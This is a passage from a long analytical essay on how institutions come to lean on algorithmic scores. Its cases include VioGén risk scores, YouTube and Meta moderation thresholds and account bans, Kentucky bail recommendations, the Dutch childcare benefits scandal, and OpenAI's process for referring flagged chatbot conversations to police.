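The investigation also found that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scored negligible or low. What this implies about the scores depends on how many of all the women assessed scored that low. If 90% did, women with higher scores would still have been about seven times as likely to be killed. The scores could therefore help decide whom to protect first and still be a poor reason to give anyone little protection.

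A form can also limit a reviewer's judgement before the software produces a score. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. According to the German research institute HIIG, the interview questions sounded open-ended but had fixed answers, with 22 options for a person's main obstacle to returning to work. GISWatch, a report series on digital rights, explains that each entry received a score from 0 to 8 and the total determined the profile. If someone's real obstacle wasn't among the 22, the clerk had to choose the nearest option, and the software scored it as if it were accurate.

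### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Spanish officers can raise a VioGén score by hand but rarely do. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, reports about the same figure, as did officials who spoke to the New York Times a decade after the study. The later figures may come from the 2014 study, so the current rate could be different.

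Eticas concludes that an algorithm is effectively making the decision. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias. Both views are consistent with a 95% acceptance rate. Officers may accept the score because it is usually right, because they don't look closely, or because changing it is too much trouble. A made-up example with 1,000 recommendations shows how these explanations can produce the same rate:

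| Why reviewers accept 95% | Wrong recommendations | Errors reviewers notice | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The score is good | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| They read only one case in four | 200 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Overriding is too much trouble | 200 | 200 | 50 | 150 |

An institution that knew only its override rate couldn't tell whether it had no errors left or 150. To find out, it could give a random sample of accepted cases to experienced staff who can't see the score. If the score is good, they should find almost nothing wrong. In either of the other situations, about 16% of accepted cases (150 out of 950) would be wrong.

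That check wouldn't show whether reviewers had missed the errors or noticed them and kept quiet. Records of how long reviewers spent on each case and whether they opened the underlying documents would help, as would an experiment that let a random half of the staff override without giving reasons. If that group's overrides rose from 50 towards 200 per 1,000 cases, and the extra ones were mostly correct, the requirement to give reasons had been discouraging correct overrides. If the number barely changed, the institution should check whether reviewers have enough time to read.

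Later outcomes are harder to interpret. Suppose an officer raises a woman's score, she gets more protection, and her former partner stays away. In the records, she looks like a low-risk woman whose score the officer raised for no reason. Comparing harm between women whose scores officers raised and women whose scores they didn't raise could therefore make good overrides look like mistakes.

Override counts can also miss disagreement. A Polish clerk who thought a profile was wrong might have been able to get a different one by choosing another answer from the list. Some Allegheny screeners reran scores with altered details, and if they did so to get the result they wanted, the records would show them agreeing with the software.

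A high override rate is also ambiguous. Australian Catholic University's investigators dismissed about a quarter of referrals, five times the rate at which Spanish officers reportedly changed VioGén's scores. The investigators may have been more careful than the officers, or the university may have referred more weak cases to them.

In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Eticas reports that officers using VioGén raise the score even less often when they feel overworked. The software doesn't become more accurate when officers are busy, so unless the cases that arrive at those times are easier to score, some officers are probably accepting results that they would have changed if they had had more time.

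## Threshold creep on social media platforms

An institution can give a score more influence without changing how its reviewers work. It can lower a threshold, attach a more serious consequence to the same threshold, or apply the score to people or content that nobody tested it on. Each change can turn an aid for sorting cases into a way of deciding them, even if nobody proposes to automate decisions.

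### How a score gains power

Suppose the imaginary chat service suspends users when a conversation scores above 0.95. After staff miss a real threat, a manager lowers the threshold to 0.9, intending the change to last a week, but nobody has the job of raising it again. A new version of the classifier can have the same effect even if the threshold stays at 0.95. If it scores everything slightly higher, more conversations will pass 0.95, including some that the old version would have scored 0.9. Some changes become public, as when OpenAI changed its threshold for referring users to the police, but outsiders cannot see most of them.

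Consequences can become more severe when one team reuses another team's output. The chat service's safety team might block an answer when a message scores above 0.8, since wrongly blocking one answer does the user little harm. Another team then counts each blocked answer as a strike and closes any account with five. Five scores above 0.8 now close an account, though nobody has decided that the threshold is good enough for that. A growing backlog has a similar effect, turning a hold "pending review" that used to last an hour into a suspension of several weeks under the same rule.

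A platform may also start scoring new groups of people by default. If it launches in Kenya, its classifier will probably launch there too, although its developers may have tested it only in English. A score of 0.95 may then mean something quite different there. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites research that found bias and errors in the labelled data for Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak those languages. York and McSherry work at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group.

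### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020 YouTube abruptly changed how it used its scores. YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that its software normally finds possibly harmful videos and sends them to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When the pandemic sent reviewers home, YouTube chose to let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check.

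This was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one part of a system and researchers can compare results before and after. The figures come from YouTube's quarterly reports, as given in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
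| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000. Assuming the appeals that would have come anyway still succeeded at the old rate, about three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. This figure reflects the effect of the change better than the 50% average, which also includes appeals against the old kind of removal.

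The reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, which is best read as a minimum for the error rate. Creators appealed against fewer than 3% of removals, and others may have had a good case and not bothered. They had less reason to appeal because YouTube didn't issue strikes, which count against a channel, for videos it removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. Creators were presumably more likely to appeal when they had a good case, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the additional removals were wrong.

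The comparison has other weaknesses. The new arrangement began before the first quarter ended, so the "before" figures include some of its effects, and people may well have uploaded different things during lockdowns. The number of removals also varies a good deal in normal times. YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the same months of 2019, when its reviewers were still at work, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). YouTube also made two changes at once. It let scores trigger removals directly, and it accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

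YouTube handled the change better than most companies do. It said openly that it would remove some innocent videos, reduced the penalty because the evidence was weaker, and assigned extra staff to appeals. The surge in reinstatements didn't last. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections to the published data, lists 26,483 reinstatements for July to September 2023. The removals may have become more accurate by then, or fewer creators may have appealed.

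### Meta after 7 October 2023

Violent posts surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. In response, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers removed content. According to the Oversight Board, the change covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment, and applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta wanted to catch harmful posts that reviewers had no time to read, but the lower thresholds also meant removing more harmless ones.

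The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns one removal from this period. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video for graphic violence without human review. When the user appealed, software rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules.

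Meta reversed its decision only after the board chose the case. It could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited, but it accepted that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way because it raised awareness of the violence. An appeal is supposed to add something the original decision lacked, such as a person who reads the caption, but this video went back to a classifier, which added nothing new.

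The board thought the lower threshold "may" have contributed to the mistake. It was right to be cautious, because the video scored high enough for software to reject the appeal and might have been removed under the old threshold too. The more certain fault is that Meta's software doesn't appear to have been set up to use a warning screen when a caption condemns the violence in a video, and raising the threshold again wouldn't have fixed that.

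We can learn even less about thresholds from the board's other decision that day. Meta had removed a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. It did so under a policy against showing identifiable victims during an attack. Meta later relaxed the policy, at first only for selected accounts. The board agreed with the original policy but thought Meta had been too slow to change it.

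Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but it hadn't restored the old ones by 11 December, 65 days after the attack. By then, as the board pointed out, the circumstances were different. Posts about the hospital didn't involve terrorists broadcasting their own atrocities, and with few journalists able to enter Gaza, videos from residents had become an important source of news. Meta gave no date for raising the thresholds in its reply. It said it had already restored the video and would give no further updates on the case because the board had made no recommendations, according to PBS's *Meta’s Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*.

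Meta withheld the usual strikes when its software removed copies of videos that its specialist teams had already judged to break the rules. The board thought this helped but was not enough, because users who keep their accounts still lose something important if they can't post evidence of a possible war crime.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Meta lowered its threshold for offensive Instagram comments from 80% to 40% across part of the region, and then to 25% for Palestinians alone. Meta said this was because more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a summary by one of the Journal's reporters, describes objections from Muslim employees, one of whom thought the change conflicted with the company's public statements.

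If those percentages were real probabilities, three in four comments that scored exactly 25% would have been harmless. By the cost rule for thresholds, a threshold of 80% makes sense if wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a violation, while 25% makes sense only if wrongly hiding a comment is a third as bad as missing a violation.

Meta's explanation could justify lowering the threshold somewhat, because when violations become more common, a comment with a given score is more likely to break the rules than the score indicates. But for a score of 25% to mean what 80% had meant before, the odds that a comment broke the rules would have to be 12 times as high as when Meta calibrated the software. A rise that large is possible in the first weeks of a war, and Meta could have checked by having Arabic speakers read a few hundred comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

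There was good reason to check, because Meta's software had a poor record in Arabic. York and McSherry cite an internal document, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which said that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, presumably meaning that 77% of the posts it deleted were harmless. A lower threshold does the most damage where the score is least accurate. Lowering it for one group also treats people unequally, even where the score is accurate. A harmless comment that scored 30% would stay up if an Israeli wrote it but not if a Palestinian did.

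### Meta asks for more confidence

In January 2025 Meta moved in the opposite direction, announcing that it would require much higher confidence from its systems before they removed a post and would concentrate automated searches on illegal and severe content. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes (SmarterArticles, 2026, *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*).

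Meta has since reported fewer mistakes. By August 2025 it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). It then published its worldwide precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the middle of 2026.

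These figures are consistent only if Meta also removed far less content. Kaplan's estimate implies that 10–20% of removals were wrong before the change, and about 10% were wrong afterwards, so the share of mistakes at best halved. If the United States resembled the rest of the world, a 75% fall in the number of mistakes means that removals fell by at least half. Meta's *False Positive Volume* page explains that more enforcement produces more mistakes even when precision is stable. Fewer wrongful removals still benefit the people who would have suffered them, but most of that benefit probably came from removing less content rather than from judging it more accurately.

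It is harder to tell what Meta now misses. The company publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content, and reports that it has stayed about the same in most areas. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook, from roughly 0.155% to 0.205%, and by about half on Instagram. Meta attributes this to world events. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell over the same period, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

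Social Media Today is more sceptical, pointing to a 7% fall in the hateful content that Meta finds before users report it and a steep drop in action against bullying. The measured prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to better training for the reviewers who label its samples. If so, the rise is partly a change in measurement, and the earlier figures were too low. The evidence that Meta reduced mistakes is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about the harm this allowed.

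Even 90% precision leaves many mistakes at this scale. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, cites Meta's counts of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total. The number can also jump without any change of policy. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period at the end of 2025.

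### Account bans in 2026

A wrongly removed post can also count towards the loss of an account. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the decision on the threats against a female journalist, describes two routes to a permanent ban. One violation is enough if Meta considers it serious enough, as with child sexual exploitation. Otherwise, violations can earn strikes, which expire after a year, and Meta disables accounts that reach a set number. The only earlier restriction on Instagram that Meta described to the board stops a user from broadcasting live.

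Requiring several strikes before a ban would protect users well if each mistake were independent. With 9% of removals wrong, the chance that five removals on one account were all wrong would be about six in a million. But a classifier that mistakes one of a swimming teacher's photographs for nudity will probably mistake the next one too, so five strikes can all come from the same error. Violations that bring an immediate ban lack even this protection. Meta's precision figures measure content removals, so they can't show how often its bans are wrong.

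The board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it, and many believed no human had reviewed the ban or the appeal. The commenters were self-selected, and some may be mistaken or lying, so the comments can't be used to estimate how common wrongful bans are.

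Some of the mistakes are indisputable. SmarterArticles retells the case of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician whose business account Meta disabled in 2025 after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta refused her appeal, but restored the account and apologised after ABC News asked about it.

Meta says that people do decide these appeals. When Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use AI more widely and rely less on outside contractors, it said people would keep a key role in some decisions, including appeals against account bans. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that expert teams make "the final decision" on these appeals. According to The Next Web, Meta also told the New York Times that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned the five users the newspaper asked about. This is a fair defence of the new tools, but it does little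 to help users banned by the old ones.

Jasmine Ault's experience is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise about appeals. Meta shut down the Toronto woman's accounts in September 2026, six months after making the promise. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she could reach only chatbots. According to SmarterArticles, Meta closed her appeal within minutes, and she got another chatbot after paying $14.99 for better support. She suspects that someone had tried to hack her account. Meta didn't directly answer The Canadian Press's questions and referred the agency to a blog post about its support tools.

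A person could have rejected Ault's appeal in a few minutes, so the speed doesn't prove that software did it. Meta has certainly let software close appeals about posts. It did so in the hospital case and in a later group of cases, where the Oversight Board found that an automated tool had closed users' appeals to have posts taken down. Meta could settle whether software also rejects ban appeals by publishing how many of them a person read. In a reply quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the board's June decision and promised an update after a review.

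Platforms can also ban accounts because of a signal that no longer fits how people use them. On 17 October 2026, during nationwide protests against President Trump, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the organisers, No Kings. Legum's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and couldn't post for some time after that. Meta apologised. Its explanation was that a tool linked to Anthropic's Claude had read posts and hashtags about four times as fast as a person would (The News International, *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account*, 2026). Speed may once have been a good sign of abuse, but it becomes less reliable as ordinary users have AI agents browse for them.

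*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports accusations of censorship because such bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. The No Kings suspension doesn't establish political bias, since Meta's technical explanation is plausible and the company reversed the ban the same afternoon. But Meta often gives no clear reason for a ban, which leaves the user unable to tell a political decision from a classifier error.

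### What the published figures count

Most of the figures that platforms publish about automation measure whether software or a person detected a violation first. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed that spring. For comments, the figure was over 99% in early 2019 and 99.5% in the third quarter of 2023. A video that software detects first counts as "automated flagging" whether or not a reviewer watched it before removal, so a platform could stop using reviewers without changing this number. In 2023 the Oversight Board again urged Meta to publish more useful figures, namely the number of automated removals under each rule and how many of those removals people later reverse.

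Early in the pandemic, the EFF warned that measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it. In July 2026, it concluded that this had happened, because automated moderation is now a permanent part of how platforms work (EFF, 2026). The EFF is right about automation in general, but the pandemic only partly explains it, since Facebook was already using AI to find extremist posts by 2017. Companies can also raise thresholds, not just lower them, as Meta's 2025 change shows.

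York and McSherry's eight recommendations include having software flag and prioritise posts for people to interpret, and having human moderators decide every appeal promptly. Having people make every removal decision would be impractical at Meta's scale, but having them decide appeals is much more realistic. Meta's counts imply roughly 490 million removals in the third quarter of 2025. If users appealed against 3% of them, about the rate at YouTube in 2020, and each appeal took two minutes, Meta would need around 1,000 full-time reviewers. More users might appeal if they expected a person to read what they wrote, but even three times as many appeals would need only about 3,000 reviewers.

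## Workload, blame and cost: why institutions lean on the score

An institution can let a score decide cases without anyone choosing to. Reviewers who have too little time to read, or who expect trouble when they disagree with the software, will accept its output more often, even if official policy leaves the decisions to people. Once reviewers accept nearly all of the output, managers have reason to ask why they are paying for review.

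### Seconds per conversation

Suppose the imaginary chat service has ten reviewers who each read for six hours a day. Together they have 216,000 seconds a day, or 432 seconds for each of the 500 conversations in the queue. The last column of the table is based on a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Conversations a day | Reviewers | Seconds for each | Words a reviewer can read |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
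| 500 | 10 | 432 | 1,728 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 216 | 864 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 108 | 432 |
| 10,094 | 10 | 21 | 86 |

The last row is the number of conversations the classifier flagged in the earlier example. In 21 seconds, a reviewer can read the message the software highlighted and perhaps the next one, but is unlikely to reach a later message that names a school and a date.

If flags double and staff numbers don't, the service could still give each conversation seven minutes, but the backlog would grow by 500 conversations a day. After 30 days it would reach 15,000, and a newly flagged conversation would wait a month for review. The service could instead raise the review threshold so that only 500 conversations reach the queue each day, which would protect the quality of each review but leave more real plans unread. Shortening the reviews is the option managers are least likely to notice, because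 their weekly figures include the backlog but not the paragraphs a reviewer skipped.

Targets for how often reviewers agree with the software can add to the pressure. Suppose the software recommends bans and is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who judged every case correctly would agree with it 80% of the time, so a manager who demanded 95% agreement would reprimand that reviewer but not one who accepted every recommendation.

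Time targets have a similar effect. If a careful review takes seven minutes and accepting the recommendation takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who must average three minutes can read fewer than four cases in ten carefully. Few institutions publish such targets, so it is hard to tell how common they are. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research that traces automation bias partly to motivation and organisation. The institution using the software controls these factors, so better software design wouldn't remove a time target.

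### The mistake that leaves a record

If a reviewer dismisses a conversation that scored 0.94 and the user later attacks someone, investigators will find the score and the reviewer's name in the same record. If the reviewer bans a harmless user, the record will probably never show that the user was harmless. OpenAI came under public pressure over the first kind of mistake after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

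The cost rule for thresholds shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose the company considers a wrongful ban and a missed plan equally bad, so a reviewer should ban a user only if the chance of a real plan is at least 50%. Suppose also that every missed plan comes to light, but only 3% of wrongful bans do. For a reviewer who mainly wants to stay out of trouble, the threshold is then 0.03/(0.03 + 1), or about 3%. In the earlier example, 12% of the conversations in the queue involved a plan, so this reviewer would ban the typical user in the queue.

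Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people do judge this way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, compared with half when AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when AI had spotted it.

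Participants were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants the AI's error rate cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI had again correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Grayson Baird, a co-author, argues that contradicting the software has become too risky for radiologists, and that their caution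 leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

Both experiments used invented cases and lay participants, and neither tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who ordered needless tests because of a false alarm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier US evidence that jurors more often blame doctors who reject AI recommendations, but notes that in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability.

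### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A reviewer may follow a score out of fear of blame or because they trust the software, and the two motives are hard to separate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in which a recommendation came without any new prediction.

Kentucky judges set bail by phone, in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could also tell them whether a checklist of risk factors rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The checklist stayed the same, and judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

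If judges cared only about predictions, the recommendation should have changed nothing, since they could already hear the risk level. If they also worried about blame, it should have made release without money bail more common, because a judge could now point to the state's advice if a released defendant committed a crime.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. It did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

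That figure overstates the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright therefore compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation could have added at most 6.2 points, the difference between the two gaps.

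To estimate the smallest effect the recommendation could have had, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap in lenient bail across that line was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after, which implies that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the line between moderate and high risk. Because 16% of defendants just above that line got lenient bail, the effect is a relative increase of 30–40%.

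The study is good evidence that a recommendation changes decisions even when it carries almost no new information. It is weaker evidence about blame, which Albright didn't measure. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they thought they should, or because giving a reason was a small nuisance. Albright is suitably cautious in the abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describing the results as consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

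Elections provide more direct evidence that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they returned to normal soon afterwards. An approaching election makes releasing a defendant riskier for the judge without making the defendant more dangerous. The extra compliance made little difference to how often defendants committed new offences or missed court.

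In Kentucky the recommendation made judges more lenient. An institution that worries about needless bans could use the same effect by having the form recommend dismissal below a certain score, which would give reviewers protection from blame for clearing people as well as for acting against them. The cutoff is a policy choice. Kentucky's recommendation applied to 90% of defendants, although judges had previously released only 32% without money bail.

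### Human review as cover for a weak tool

Institutions can also use their reviewers to deflect blame. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that give people a role in government decisions made with software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

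Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiment with Chen, argues that such policies fail because people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and do harm because everyone assumes people are good at it. An agency can justify adopting a tool it wouldn't trust to work alone by saying that staff will catch the errors, then blame the staff when they don't. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility.

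Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it in practice, and then to submit that evidence for public approval. He doesn't want them simply to remove the people.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that the evidence is more mixed, since operators have caught errors in some settings. They think oversight can work if the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, can control their own actions (including staying attentive), and wants to reduce the risk. By this standard, a chat reviewer who can dismiss any case has enough power, but can't learn enough about the case in the 21 seconds they have to read it.

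The field evidence supports Sterz and colleagues' view that oversight can work. In the Colorado hotline trial, which appeared after Green's article, children did better when staff could see a score and were free to ignore it. But Green's point about blame doesn't depend on how good the reviewers are, because even excellent reviewers can shield an agency from blame for a tool it should never have bought.

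An experiment with 274 people shows how a reviewer can be responsible in name only. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had participants supervise a simulated delivery drone and choose an action when it got into difficulty. Software left all six possible actions available, or only four, two or one. In the last round, every available action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Those with two options felt as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A reviewer whose form offers only "accept" and an option that can't solve the problem may therefore sign the decision without feeling responsible for it.

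Accuracy improved only in the group with a single option, where people had almost nothing to decide, which is awkward for supporters of human oversight. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a person in such cases. The participants were amateurs and no real drone was at risk, but an institution that keeps a person only to take the blame should have to answer that question.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

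According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand. In principle, the scores were used for triage and a person checked each case.

But nobody told the officials why the model had chosen an application. An official who knows that the stated income looks too low can check it, but one who knows only that the file is suspicious has to search all of it, and almost any irregularity may seem to explain the score. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so a family could attract suspicion for a reason the official never saw and couldn't discount. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful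 and discriminatory.

Political pressure made clearing a family riskier than accusing one. Politicians had been demanding tougher action against benefit fraud, especially after the press reported in 2013 that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authority had demanded full repayment from parents over small errors, so a score that predicted inaccuracy could lead to a penalty suited to fraud.

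Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and carers were falsely accused. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Not all of these accusations were the model's errors. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its report, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. A more accurate model wouldn't have prevented officials from ruining families over a missing document. The officials' review also failed to protect families from the model, and it let the authority treat a suspicion as something a person had checked. Such tools are still disputed, and in May 2026 a Dutch commission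 urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

### Review as an expense

Once software gives every case a score, a manager can ask what reviewers add. If a review costs $3, deciding half of the chat service's 500 daily cases by score alone would save about $270,000 a year. The company's budget would include this saving but not the harm to wrongly banned users.

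YouTube let software replace reviewers in 2020 because the pandemic had sent them home, but the recent cuts at large platforms are deliberate. *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* (TRT Haber) reports that TikTok announced hundreds of redundancies among its moderators as part of a move to AI. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes cuts at TikTok and Meta affecting hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. It also reports that the companies are moving some of the work elsewhere, so some of these jobs have gone to cheaper or more distant people, not to software. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that sacked TikTok workers are fighting the decision.

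Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, including some on the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The following month, Meta said that AI already did half of its content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline is therefore misleading, because the 90% refers to that workload and not to staff.

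Meta justifies its move to AI content moderation by citing tests in which its new systems made fewer mistakes than people and found more violations. The move would also spare moderators some traumatic material. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes another writer who complains that critics object to traumatising moderators and then object when AI replaces them.

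When a team cuts reviewers, the time left for each case depends on how many cases software takes over. Suppose a team loses two-thirds of its staff. If software takes over 90% of the cases, the remaining reviewers have more than three times as long as before for each case they handle. If software takes over only half, they have a third less time per case, and the cases left for them are probably the harder ones.

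Meta employees told the Guardian of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to Heer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. The employees were anonymous and spoke during mass redundancies. Their complaints and Meta's test results could both be true, because the results are averages. Software that is better on average may still be worse in Kiswahili, where a missing reviewer would then matter most.

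### When following the score is the risky choice

Fear of blame can also lead judges to reject the software's advice. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often detain defendants whom the software recommends releasing. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation can still end up in the news, so the new advice in Kentucky reduced the fear of releasing people but didn't remove it. Judges who override these recommendations are avoiding the mistake that the public would notice, which may mean following high scores and ignoring low ones.

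A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges differ widely in how closely they follow risk scores, and that their organisations influence how much they resist the scores. Managers can make disagreement less risky for staff by asking them for reasons when they accept a high score and defending them when they carefully dismiss one.

Institutions sometimes punish people for trusting a score too much. The officers disciplined in Detroit are one example, and the federal ruling that let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit go ahead gives police departments a financial reason to want better evidence than a match. But both cases involved an arrest, which creates records, and a person wrongly arrested may find a lawyer. A user wrongly banned by the chat service may have only an appeal form, and if software rejects the appeal, no reviewer will learn that the ban was a mistake.

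## Chatbot conversations and reports to the police

At the big chatbot companies, as far as they have explained their methods, software picks out a conversation and a person reads it before the company contacts the police, so a high score alone doesn't lead to a police report. The standard that person applies determines what happens next. In 2026 a mass shooting in Canada made OpenAI's standard the subject of lawsuits and a public apology.

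### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. It applies a different test at each step:

| Step | Who decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software, including classifiers and reasoning models | Are there signs of a rule violation or of harm? |
| First review | Trained staff | Read in context, does the conversation break the rules or suggest that the user may commit violence? |
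| Ban | OpenAI, after staff review | Did the user do something that the rules punish with a ban? |
| Further investigation | Staff with more context and expertise | How high is the risk, judged by structured criteria? |
| Police report | OpenAI, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | Is there an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others"? |

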